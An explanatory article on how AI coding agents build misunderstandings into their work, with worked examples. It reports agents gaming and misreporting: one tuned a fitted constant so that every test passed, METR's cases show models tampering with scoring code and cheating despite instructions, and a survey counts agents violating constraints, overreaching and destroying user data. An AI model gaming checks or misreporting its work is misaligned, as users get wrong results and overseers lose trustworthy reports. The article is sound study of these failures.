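# Detecting misunderstandings that AI coding agents build into their own work

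## Coding agents and the ways their work is checked

A coding agent is a language model that works in a software loop, reading a programming project's files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. The user describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, tries it and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples.

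A bug is a slip in carrying out a job the agent understands correctly, such as writing a plus sign where a minus sign belongs. In a misunderstanding, the agent writes sound code for the wrong problem because it has a false belief about what the user wants, how the existing system works or how the subject matter works. The code runs and its tests may well pass, so the usual signs of trouble are missing, and later work can come to depend on the false belief before anyone notices it. Ordinary checks miss such errors because of how an agent works and what each check compares its code with.

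### The model, the loop and the context

A coding agent is a language model together with the software around it, which engineers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and it needs the harness to open a file or run a program. The developer Michael Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, likens the model to a brain and the harness to a body.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and the model work together in OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints the contents of a file. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model.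 A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, whether or not the work is correct. That message may say that the work is complete or ask the user a question.

A trajectory is the step-by-step record of the model's thoughts, its actions and the results it received. According to Anthropic's user guide *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code keeps this record in a plain-text file on the user's machine, writing down every message, tool use and result. A person can go back through such a record to look for the step at which an agent first went wrong.

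The prompt grows as the harness adds to it, but every model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call, known as its context window. When a conversation nears this limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary, a step engineers call compaction. Anthropic warns in its guide that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. Larger windows help only up to a point. Osmani observes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (word fragments) fills up, and that the model's performance declines well before it is full. If a user mentions in the first few minutes that all prices in a table exclude tax, that remark could therefore be gone by the time the agent writes the invoice code.

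A session is one continuous run of work with an agent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Only the code and any written notes carry over. In Claude Code, the notes consist of a file of standing instructions from the user and a file that the agent keeps for itself. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's file load at the start of each session. In a new session, the agent therefore learns about the project largely from what earlier sessions left behind, including any mistakes.

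### One small task from request to finished change

Suppose an online shop charges 5 euros for delivery, and its owner asks an agent to make delivery free for orders over 100 euros. Anthropic's guide describes an agent's work as three overlapping phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result.

The agent searches the project for the word "delivery", finds the function that calculates the charge, and opens it along with the file that defines an order. An order has a field named "total". The agent changes the function so that the charge is zero if the total is greater than 100. It then writes two tests to check that an order with a total of 108 euros ships free and that one with a total of 60 euros pays 5 euros for delivery. It runs these and the project's existing tests. They all pass, and the agent reports that delivery is now free for orders over 100 euros. Control then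 returns to the owner. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* describes the same moment in another small job, adding a "like" button. The agent "hands back something it believes works", and the user then checks it by hand.

In this shop, though, the total includes 20 percent sales tax, and the owner meant 100 euros' worth of goods before tax. Customers whose goods cost more than 83.33 euros but no more than 100 therefore get free delivery by mistake. For example, goods priced at 90 euros come to a total of 108 euros. The field exists, the comparison points the right way and the arithmetic is correct, but the agent misunderstood "orders over 100 euros" and took the field's name as confirmation of its reading.

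### What each check compares the code with

A specification is a statement of what a program should do. The owner's one-line request is a very incomplete specification. It leaves open whether tax and discounts count, and what happens when a customer returns half the order. The rest of the specification exists only in the owner's head, the shop's terms of sale and the conventions of the existing code. Every check on the agent's work compares the code with some part of the specification or with a substitute for it.

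A compiler translates source code into a form the machine can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language or conflicts with the code's own declarations. If the agent had misspelled the name of the field, or compared a number with a piece of text, a strict compiler would have rejected the code. But the compiler accepts an amount with tax in place of an amount without tax, because both are numbers. A programmer can make it reject any mixture of the two by declaring them as different types, but somebody has to know first that the difference matters.

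A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. The source of that answer is called the oracle, and it may be a calculation by hand, a published table, a customer's complaint or the judgment of whoever wrote the test. The oracle for the two new delivery tests was the agent's own reading of the request, so the tests repeated the agent's error. The oracle for the project's older tests was the expectations of the people who wrote them. If one of those tests had specified that a customer with 90 euros of goods pays for delivery, it would have failed, and the agent would have had a reason to look again. Without a test in that narrow range, the older tests show only that the rest of the shop still behaves as before.

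In code review, a second person or model reads the change before it joins the main program. Reviewers compare the code with their own understanding of the request, the system and the subject. A colleague who knows that the shop's totals include tax may quickly see the problem, but one who knows only the programming language is likely to miss it, because the condition is tidy and both tests pass.

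Agents also add to reviewers' work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools. With agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. These figures measure reviewers' workload, not how often agents misunderstand requests, because a revision may correct a misread request or just a badly chosen name.

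Sometimes another program already does all or most of the job. For example, the shop may be replacing an older website that applied the same delivery rule. A tester can then run both programs on the same orders and look for differences, using the older program as the oracle. This has a large advantage over testing by hand because the older program supplies answers that the agent did not make up, and it can do so for thousands of inputs. A batch of last month's orders would immediately reveal the 90-euro case. The comparison still depends on people choosing a reference program that does what the owner now wants and giving both programs matching inputs. If the old program expects the value of the goods and the tester passes it the total with tax, both programs will give the same wrong answer.

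A check can therefore only be as correct as the understanding behind it. Even a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification says what the user meant. In the shop, the number of checks mattered less than where they came from. Ten more tests based on the same reading of the request would have passed as easily as the first two, while an owner who looked at a single receipt for 90 euros of goods could have found the error without reading any code. Looking at the receipt would have been an independent check, meaning one that would not repeat the misunderstanding it is meant to catch.

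### How capable agents are in late 2026, and how much people delegate to them

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Drawing on The Information's coverage, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

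Results were weaker where the work called for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons bear on misunderstandings only indirectly, because of how METR built the tasks. METR describes the tasks in its earlier suite as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can score. The writer of such a task has already settled most of the questions that the shop owner left open. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was judged holistically instead of scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important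 Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the two companies. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Misread requests may account for part of that gap, but real work differs from benchmark tasks in many other ways, and the ratios do not show how much each difference contributes.

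Developers now delegate much of their coding to agents. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), by the programming tool maker JetBrains, reports a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers. Between May and July 2026, 90 percent used agents at work at least weekly, and 68 percent used them daily. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, respondents estimated that agents wrote an average of about 47 percent of their code in full, and about 22 percent put the share above 80 percent. These estimates are self-reported in broad brackets and vary a good deal by region and programming language. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code as of April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall. Google's engineers still have to approve that code, so a growing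 share of their work is judging changes they did not write.

### From syntax errors to wrong assumptions

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, dismissed coding agents with the words "they just don't work." In November he was still writing about 80 percent of his code by hand, but by December agents were writing 80 percent of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Writing on X in January 2026, he called the change a large net improvement. He also thought the agents' mistakes had shifted from simple syntax errors to subtle conceptual errors of the kind a hasty junior developer might make.

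In a passage that atmoio reproduces in *There is no skill in AI coding*, Karpathy said that the models' most common error was to make "wrong assumptions on your behalf and just run along with them". He added that they do not ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. If he is right, errors have shifted from syntax mistakes, which a compiler catches within seconds, to wrong assumptions, which can pass the compiler and any test based on the same assumption.

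This is one practitioner's view, based on a few weeks of intensive work with the models of late 2025. Karpathy saw those weeks as a turning point, writing in a February post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Newer models have followed, and other users have encountered different behavior. Lynch left an agent with a long task one night in 2026 and found in the morning that it had stopped after two minutes to ask what to name a branch, the separate copy of the code it was to work on. That agent did seek clarification, but on a point Lynch considered superficial.

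## An example: a physics program built on the wrong design

In April 2026 a wrong assumption of this kind held up a physics project for 33 of its 57 sessions. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (May 2026), the cosmologist Nhat-Minh Nguyen describes supervising Claude Code for 12 work days while it wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The agent had an established program, CLASS-PT, to copy from and test against, but it still chose a design that could not give the right answer. It later added a made-up constant that got every test to pass.

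CLASS-PT already makes these predictions. The new version uses JAX, a Python library that can also calculate derivatives, which measure how each prediction changes when an input changes. Researchers who fit a theory to survey data have to try many sets of inputs, and *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) explains that derivatives speed up this search dramatically.

### Why the damping depends on the angle

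Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the positions of galaxies. Two galaxies are slightly more likely to be about 150 megaparsecs (nearly 500 million light years) apart than a little closer or farther apart. Cosmologists call this pattern baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO). They usually study it in the power spectrum, a curve that shows how strongly galaxies cluster at each length scale. The preferred distance appears in that curve as a series of small wiggles.

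The wiggles fade as the universe evolves. Ivanov and Sibiryakov (2018) explain in *Infrared Resummation for Biased Tracers in Redshift Space* that large-scale flows of matter move pairs of galaxies closer together or farther apart, which blurs the preferred distance. A program accounts for this by damping, which shrinks the wiggles without changing the smooth part of the curve.

The blurring looks worse along the line of sight. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, the stretching of its light, but the galaxy's own motion toward or away from us also changes the redshift. This shifts the galaxy's apparent distance but not its position on the sky. The wiggles therefore need more damping along the line of sight than across it. Physicists call damping that varies with direction anisotropic.

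*Non-linear perturbation theory extension of the Boltzmann code CLASS* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the reference program, gives the formula. CLASS-PT multiplies the wiggly part of the spectrum by exp(−k²Σ²). Here k is the wavenumber, which is larger for shorter length scales, and Σ² measures the blurring. Σ² depends on the angle to the line of sight. It is (1 + f)² times as large along the line of sight as across it, where f is the growth rate of cosmic structure. If f is 0.8, the exponent is 3.24 times as large, so a wiggle that keeps 70 percent of its height across the line of sight keeps only about 31 percent along it.

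### Two routes through the reference program

Cosmologists usually condense clustering at different angles into three curves called multipoles. One is the average over all angles, and the other two measure how clustering varies with angle. Any program that predicts multipoles has to average over angles at some point, and CLASS-PT can do this in two ways.

With the damping switched off, the spectrum is a polynomial in μ, the cosine of the angle to the line of sight. The averages of μ², μ⁴ and so on are fixed fractions, so the developers could calculate them in advance and store the results in matrices. CLASS-PT then gets each multipole from two matrix multiplications, without calculating the spectrum at any particular angle. With the damping switched on, it uses a slower method. It calculates the terms separately, damps the wiggly ones according to the angle, assembles the full spectrum and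 only then averages numerically, using 40 weights. Chudaykin and colleagues state plainly when each method applies.

The fast route cannot include angle-dependent damping. The damping is an exponential, so its series in μ has infinitely many terms, unlike a polynomial, and their sizes change with the length scale. *Anisotropic three-point statistics of the peculiar velocity and galaxy density fields* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in a related calculation, where the damping "repopulates all higher orders" of an otherwise finite expansion. Anyone who truncates the series therefore has to check that they have kept enough terms. If a program averages over the angle before applying the damping, it loses the angular information needed to apply the damping correctly.

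The agent built CLAX-PT around precomputed averages of this kind, with the same damping in every direction. This counts as a misunderstanding of the existing system as well as of the physics, because the 2020 paper and the source code both contained the right method. Nguyen reports that the agent had surveyed all of CLASS-PT before the trouble began, so it had not overlooked the code.

The simpler assumption, direction-independent damping, can be accurate enough for some parts of the calculation. When Chudaykin and colleagues tried it in parts of their own, it left oscillating errors too large to ignore in one family of terms, but in another, which takes the most computing time, it added an error of no more than about 0.1 percent to the full spectrum. A specialist can use the shortcut only where the error is small, but the agent had built it into the structure of the whole program.

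### What the agent solved without help

Nguyen logged 15 issues and sorted them by how much help the agent needed. The agent solved ten alone, mostly by comparing its program's intermediate numbers with those from CLASS-PT until it found where they differed. In one case it had read a matrix in the wrong storage order, in another it had multiplied by an extra factor left over from a unit conversion, and in a third it had copied only some of the terms in a long formula. One of the ten was a fault in a test, caused by a multipole that passes through zero. Near that point, even a tiny difference becomes a huge percentage error.

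Two more issues took less time because the physicist saw that a result had the wrong magnitude. The agent had been comparing the shapes of curves, and a curve with the right shape can still be too high or too low everywhere.

Of the three remaining issues, one is the wrong design and two concern the made-up constant, which Nguyen counted once when the agent added it and again when it was removed. Nguyen accepts that a stricter count would give 13 or 14 issues. A tally in the appendix lists the faulty test separately, and its total of ten autonomous issues is correct only if adding the made-up constant is one of them. The count of ten successes is correct if the faulty test replaces that entry.

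The classification relies partly on memory, because the log records each fix but not who proposed it. A second classification from the same log, made without seeing the original table, gave the same level of help for 12 of the 15 issues. The counts are also a poor measure of effort, because the first 12 issues together took far fewer sessions than the last three.

The paper also doesn't show how often a physicist is right when an agent is wrong. Nguyen stepped in only after several sessions without progress, and so saw the agent's failures much more closely than any good decisions a supervisor might have spoiled. The paper reports no case in which the physicist's intuition misled the project, and Nguyen acknowledges this as selection bias.

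### Thirty-three sessions of adjusting coefficients

When the agent turned to the multipoles with damping, its results differed from the reference by 8 to 86 percent. It assumed the coefficients were wrong, and in session after session it changed a coefficient, reran the comparison and recorded the result. This was a reasonable way to start, since wrong factors and missing terms had caused most of the earlier errors and the same method had fixed them. But the agent kept the same design in every attempt, and no set of coefficients could make it correct.

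The oracle tests reported large errors throughout, whereas in the delivery example every test passed. But the agent could not tell from them whether the fault lay in a number or in the structure around it. Nguyen writes that this issue, like the constant, evaded the tests, which is true only in that narrow sense.

The agent's changelog of what it had tried carried over between sessions, but it did not help with that question. It worked well for ordinary bugs. After the agent fixed the spacing of a grid of wavenumbers on the third day, no later session returned to it. During the long stall, the entries were careful, consistent and without repetition, and each session could read them as a list of coefficients already ruled out and try the next. Nguyen credits the changelog in the abstract with bringing the stalled search to light, but writes in the discussion section that shared notes could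 not reveal this kind of stagnation. Both can be true if a person reads the notes across many sessions and asks why the error isn't falling.

The physicist then asked the agent, in general terms, to reconsider its approach, but the agent kept to the part of CLASS-PT it had chosen. The physicist next gave it a physics hint, that BAO damping is anisotropic. The agent then redesigned the calculation in one session so that it assembled the spectrum angle by angle before averaging. The hint named a property that the correct answer must have and that the existing code could not have, without describing a new design.

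The physicist's hint, "anisotropic damping," may have helped by supplying a physical idea the agent lacked, or by giving it a search term that leads straight to the relevant part of the reference code. Nguyen acknowledges running no experiment to separate the two effects. The agent had already surveyed the code, which is some evidence that it didn't simply fail to find the passage, though Nguyen grants that a more aggressive search system, used with a different agent, might have found it without any hint. A proper comparison would give stuck agents one of three things: a general request to rethink the design, a physics concept with no pointer to the code, or a pointer to the code with no physics. In this project, the agent received one general request and then one hint.

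Nguyen concluded from the stall that a human should review the work if 5 to 10 sessions pass without steady improvement in the target figure. Nguyen estimates that this rule would have alerted a person to the problem at about session 30 instead of session 56. Applying it takes no knowledge of physics, only a record of the error after each session. However, the threshold comes from looking back at a single stall, and work on a hard problem may also show no gain for several sessions even when it is going well.

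The monetary cost of the lost sessions is unknown because the transcripts were gone by the time Nguyen looked for them. The loss in calendar time was modest. The log has a cluster of fixes on April 4 and the redesign on April 8, so most of the 33 sessions probably fell within about four days.

### The constant 0.27

On April 9, the day after the redesign, the agent tried to remove the remaining disagreement with CLASS-PT by adding a correction multiplied by a constant. It tuned the constant until the outputs matched. The best value was 0.27. Every oracle test passed, and the agent committed the change, saving it to the project's permanent history.

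The number corresponded to nothing in the theory or in the reference program. The agent had fitted it at a single cosmology, meaning one set of values for quantities such as the density of matter and the expansion rate. The true damping changes with these quantities, so a fixed constant can't reproduce it. Similarly, a Celsius-to-Fahrenheit converter that multiplies by five would pass a test at 10 degrees, where the correct answer is 50, but would be wrong at every other temperature. CLAX-PT is meant to be run at many different cosmologies, so the constant would have failed in ordinary use.

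Nguyen gives two accounts of how the constant was discovered. In one, the physicist asked the agent a single question: "does α = 0.27 appear anywhere in CLASS-PT?" The agent correctly answered that it did not. In the other, the discovery came from setting the constant to zero and rerunning the comparison. Errors then rose above 1 percent even in real space, where galaxies are at their true positions and redshift has no effect, which showed that the constant had been masking a structural defect in the code. Both may well have happened, but Nguyen does not explain how they fit together.

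Anyone who wants to copy the method can automate only part of it. A script can set a constant to zero, and Nguyen recommends running such limiting-case tests automatically before every commit. But removing a genuine physical coefficient would also make the errors rise, so the test shows that a constant affects the errors without showing whether it belongs there. The question about CLASS-PT settles whether it belongs, but someone has to find the number suspicious enough to ask.

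The abstract lists testing at several cosmologies among the practices it calls critical. Nguyen recommends it because it is the most direct defense against a constant tuned at one point, but it did not catch the 0.27. The same gap in testing had appeared in a closely related project. CLAX-PT builds on a program called CLAX, for which Nguyen thanks Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, as a collaborator. Mishra-Sharma's post on scientific computing describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a differentiable Boltzmann solver, a program that follows matter and light through the early universe. After a few days, the solver came within 1 percent of its reference program. For a while, though, the agent tested it at only one set of parameters, and it spent hours on bugs "that a cosmologist would spot instantly". Mishra-Sharma isn't a specialist in the subject, so the gap arose under a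 different kind of supervisor. But the two projects shared a working method and a family of models, so the second is weak independent confirmation.

The agent added the constant and replaced it 50 minutes later. It went back to the CLASS-PT source, derived the angle-dependent damping and put it inside the loop over angles that the previous day's redesign had created. The redesign evidently hadn't included the right formula, but it let the agent add, in three lines of code, the physics that 33 sessions of tuning had failed to imitate.

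### "Explanatory agency" and what one case can support

Nguyen says the agent lacked "explanatory agency", the capacity to judge explanations as well as predictions and to ask without prompting whether its whole approach is sound. The agent could explain where the 0.27 came from but did not raise the question itself. Nguyen suggests a graduate student would have grown uneasy about the unexplained number and eventually asked.

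If the main difficulty is raising the question, a routine can partly help. Nguyen suggests a "physics audit", in which the agent must say which quantity in the reference theory each new parameter represents, at the time it introduces the parameter. This would probably have kept out the 0.27. It is less clear that it would have ended the long stall, since a coefficient can represent a real quantity in a design that cannot use it properly.

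Nguyen goes further and argues that when a wrong mechanism produces the right numbers, only the physicist can detect the error. Neither error here quite fits that description. The wrong design produced wrong numbers from the start. The constant produced right numbers at the one cosmology where the agent had tuned it, and a test at a second cosmology should have exposed it without any judgment about explanations. The case is better evidence that the tests were too narrow, and that the agent misread a failing one, than that tests cannot catch some errors. The physicist's knowledge still helped, because it shortened the search and made an odd number easier to recognize.

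How much the tests can verify also depends on the task. Nguyen contrasts CLAX-PT with Anthropic's project to build a C compiler, which took Claude roughly 2,000 sessions. In Nguyen's view, a compiler is correct if its output is correct, so comparing it with a reference compiler can check everything that matters. But scientific code has to agree with a theory even under untested conditions.

The paper's broadest conclusion is that whether the output could be trusted depended mainly on the design of the supervision, not the capability of the model. Nguyen limits this conclusion to one agent, one scientific field and one supervisor. Even within those limits it is a judgment, because the project did not compare stronger and weaker models under the same rules, or the same model under different rules.

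The agent ran on Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus models available in April 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, reports that these newer models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes in testing before release. That result doesn't show whether they would question a bad design without a hint, and neither does the April project. Nguyen has published the code, the development log and the reference data, so others can give a newer model the same task, although a model trained since then may already have seen the answer.

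## Misunderstandings, bugs, ignored instructions and gamed tests

The false belief behind a misunderstanding can be about the request, the existing system or the subject matter. It may be about more than one of these, as in the physics project, but separating them helps because the right answer for each comes from a different source. The user knows what they want, the code and data show how the system works, and a textbook or specialist can explain the subject.

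An ordinary bug can produce the same wrong output as a misunderstanding. So can an agent that understands an instruction but doesn't follow it, or one that passes a test with a solution it knows defeats the test's purpose. A hypothetical program for calculating investment returns shows the differences.

### One wrong number with several possible causes

An investor gives an agent a file of daily share prices and asks for a program that reports the return on each stock. The agent uses the standard formula, which subtracts the starting price from the final price and divides the difference by the starting price. A share that rises from 100 to 110 has returned 10 percent, and a test of that case passes.

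One of the companies then splits its stock 2-for-1, replacing each share with two worth half as much. The price falls from 100 to 50. The program calculates (50 − 100) / 100 and reports a loss of 50 percent. But an investor who held 10 shares worth 1,000 in total now holds 20 shares worth 1,000 in total, so the true return is zero. The program's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't account for splits.

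Several false beliefs could lead to that 50 percent loss. The agent may have assumed that a share always represents the same fraction of a company, which is a misunderstanding of the subject matter. It may have known about splits but believed that the prices in the file were already adjusted for them, as many published price series are. That would be a misunderstanding of the existing system. Or it may have taken "return" to mean the change in the quoted price, which was −50 percent, when the investor wanted to know how much money the holding had made. The code could be identical in all these cases, so reading it would not show which false belief the agent held.

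Other kinds of error would need a different remedy:

| Kind of error | How it could arise in the returns program | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent believes that the prices in the file are enough to calculate the return | Supplying the missing fact about splits, the file or the request |
| Bug | The agent divides by the final price by accident, so a rise from 100 to 110 appears as 9.1 percent | Comparing the code with the formula the agent meant to use |
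| Ignored instruction | The investor asks for an adjustment for splits, and the agent acknowledges this but leaves it out | Checking the work against the instruction |
| Gamed test | A test expects zero for the stock that split, and the agent makes the program return zero for that stock only | Testing other stocks, since the agent already knows what the test is for |

Extra information should therefore correct a misunderstanding but may not stop an agent from gaming a test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports this with cases of models raising their scores by tampering with the scoring code or finding stored answers. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether such a plan fit the user's intention, and the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and ran each wording 20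 times. The model still planned to cheat in most runs, whereas a model that had merely misread the task should have changed its approach. Newer models may behave differently, but telling an agent what the user wants and checking whether its behavior changes is still a useful test.

METR also found cases that did not clearly fit either description. On some tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploits did match the user's intention. On one task, models used operations that the instructions had forbidden, and METR could not tell whether they were pursuing a higher score or had forgotten the rule. On another, the agent often tried to read stored answers that did not exist. It had misunderstood the task and was apparently also trying to cheat.

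### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction for human error. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that differs from what the person intended. One person in Norman's collection of slips meant to toss a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but threw it into the toilet. Norman set aside errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems.

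The psychologist James Reason calls those errors mistakes. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, he asks whether the actions went as planned and, if they did, whether they achieved the desired outcome. A doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip. A junior doctor who does not know that a patient with kidney disease needs an adjusted dose makes a mistake, because the doctor wrote the prescription as intended.

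Reason also describes mistakes in which a person applies a good rule where it does not hold. For example, during a flu epidemic, a family doctor may fail to spot that a feverish child has meningitis. This may be the closer parallel to the returns program. A current language model can explain a stock split when asked, so an agent that leaves splits out has probably failed to use a fact that was available to it. The return formula is a good rule, and the agent missed the sign that it did not apply.

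Bugs don't always correspond to slips, or misunderstandings to mistakes, under the original definitions of slips and mistakes. Norman counts "mode errors" as slips. In a mode error, a person misjudges the state of a system and, for instance, types text into an editor that is waiting for commands. Norman writes that the intention and the action are both sound and that the fault lies in how the person classified the situation. In a coding agent, that would be a misunderstanding of the existing system. Reason's mistakes include some bugs, because a programmer who understands a job perfectly can still plan a calculation that doesn't work.

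Norman's account of how people detect errors applies better. A person has to compare what happened with what they intended, at the right level. In one incident, a driver who meant the mirror asked a passenger to "adjust the window", and kept repeating the request as the passenger grew more confused. Norman suggests that the driver was checking whether the word came out properly, but not whether it was the right word. The agent's own tests in the delivery example had the same limitation.

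Reason expects mistakes to be harder to find than slips. In a later book, quoted in *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), he writes that the ideal plan for reaching a goal is not always obvious, so mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and people may still argue about them after they are found. His argument is about people and is not based on a measurement, but the same difficulty arises with a vague software request.

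Research on human error also has a category for deliberate rule-breaking, called violations. *Reducing number entry errors* illustrates all three categories with a spreadsheet of expenses. Someone who enters a false figure to claim more money commits a violation, someone who picks up the wrong receipts makes a mistake, and someone who hits the wrong key makes a slip. The same stray decimal point could come from any of the three, so a reviewer can't tell the cause from the wrong entry alone.

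Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that human and AI coding errors have fundamentally different origins. On this view, human errors come from the limits of reasoning, memory and attention, while a model's errors come from statistical patterns, and a model has no beliefs. "False belief" would then be shorthand for a pattern in the agent's work, in which its plan, code and tests all fit the same false statement and would all have to change if the agent corrected it. Anyone can look for that pattern without settling whether models have beliefs. The objection is stronger against assuming that agents' errors have the same causes as human errors. James Reason thinks that people who lack information fall back on whatever is frequent and familiar in the situation. Agents may do something similar because they learned from common code, but research on people cannot establish that.

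### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions of ordinary coding agent use from 1,639 software projects. Most came from chat histories that developers had saved in public projects between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from developers who had agreed to public logging in early 2026.

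Tang and colleagues looked for "misalignment", which they define narrowly as an episode in which the agent departs from what the developer said or evidently meant, and the developer corrects it or pushes back. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and listed possible episodes with supporting quotations. In a second pass, it discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent of them genuine.

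The model then labeled what had gone wrong in each episode and why. On a sample of 100 episodes, its labels for what went wrong matched the experts' agreed labels 84 percent of the time, and its labels for the cause matched 72 percent of the time. The experts themselves had initially agreed on the cause in only 65 percent of cases. Tang and colleagues report separate figures for agents inside a code editor and agents that developers run from the command line:

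| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code for the right task | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
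| Issued a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Misread intent is the category closest to misunderstanding the request, and misdiagnosis is the closest to misunderstanding the existing system. Together they cover between 27 and 38.5 percent of episodes; the exact share is unclear because an episode can have several labels. There is no separate category for misunderstandings of the subject matter.

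In one case of misread intent, a developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scroll, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. In a case of misdiagnosis, a developer pasted error messages that included file names. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed outdated settings, but the next build failed with the same errors.

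The labels don't cleanly separate misunderstandings from other problems, so some misunderstandings are probably in other rows of the table. The example of faulty code is a test that an agent wrote for a function that interprets years. According to the description, the agent misunderstood the function and expected 1961 where it returned 1936. In the example of a violated constraint, an agent changed a cloud configuration in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data. This is labeled as a failure to follow an instruction, but the agent may equally have misjudged what the change would do.

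In 36.49 percent of episodes, the agent failed to follow a clear instruction and no more specific cause was identified, which made this the most common category. In another 26.85 percent, the conversation did not reveal the cause. Vague or incomplete instructions contributed to 15.36 percent of all episodes and to 44.10 percent of those with misread intent. In 41.01 percent of misdiagnoses, the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project.

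In 90.50 percent of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44 percent involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. These ratings are less certain than the others, since the model's severity label matched the experts' only 64 percent of the time.

The conversation showed a resolution in 9.33 percent of episodes. In 91.49 percent of these, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent. An episode normally enters the count only if the developer objects, so errors that an agent notices first are usually left out, and the 2.99 percent figure doesn't show how often agents catch their own errors.

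Problems also tended to continue from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had a 51.9 percent chance of containing one, compared with 33.6 percent after a session without any. Each type of problem recurred more often than would be expected by chance. Uncorrected false beliefs could produce this pattern, but so could a difficult project or a developer who complains readily, and the figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

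From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Faulty code, misdiagnosis and overreach made up a shrinking share of episodes, while agents' violations of developers' constraints and inaccurate reports of their own work made up a growing share. The share of misread intent showed no significant trend among either editor or command-line agents. These results only partly fit Karpathy's impression that agents' errors had shifted from syntax to wrong assumptions, because coding errors became relatively less common but misread intent did not clearly increase.

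### Misunderstandings that nobody noticed

Tang and colleagues could not count misunderstandings that nobody noticed. If the investor reads and believes that a stock has lost half its value, the conversation contains no objection, and the session counts as free of misalignment. The same happens if the shop owner doesn't realize that some customers are getting free delivery by mistake. Developers who notice an error may also fix it themselves without telling the agent. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that agents improved, that developers checked less carefully, or both.

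The filtering also removed about 1,200 candidate records that depended on facts about the project that the quotations did not show, such as the correct value of a number in the code. Discarding claims without evidence was reasonable, but those facts are often the ones that would reveal a misunderstanding.

Researchers can find some of these errors by building software with coding tools and examining the results. Columbia University's DAPLab used five such tools to build more than 15 applications, in tests that ran up to November 2025. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. One was "business logic mismatch", in which the code runs but implements the business's rules incorrectly.

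In DAPLab's example, a shop wants to take 10 percent off orders over $40, but the agent takes 10 percent off individual items over $40. For an order with one item at $50 and another at $30, the customer should pay $72 but pays $75. For three items at $20 each, the customer should pay $54 but pays the full $60. A test with a single $50 item would pass under either rule.

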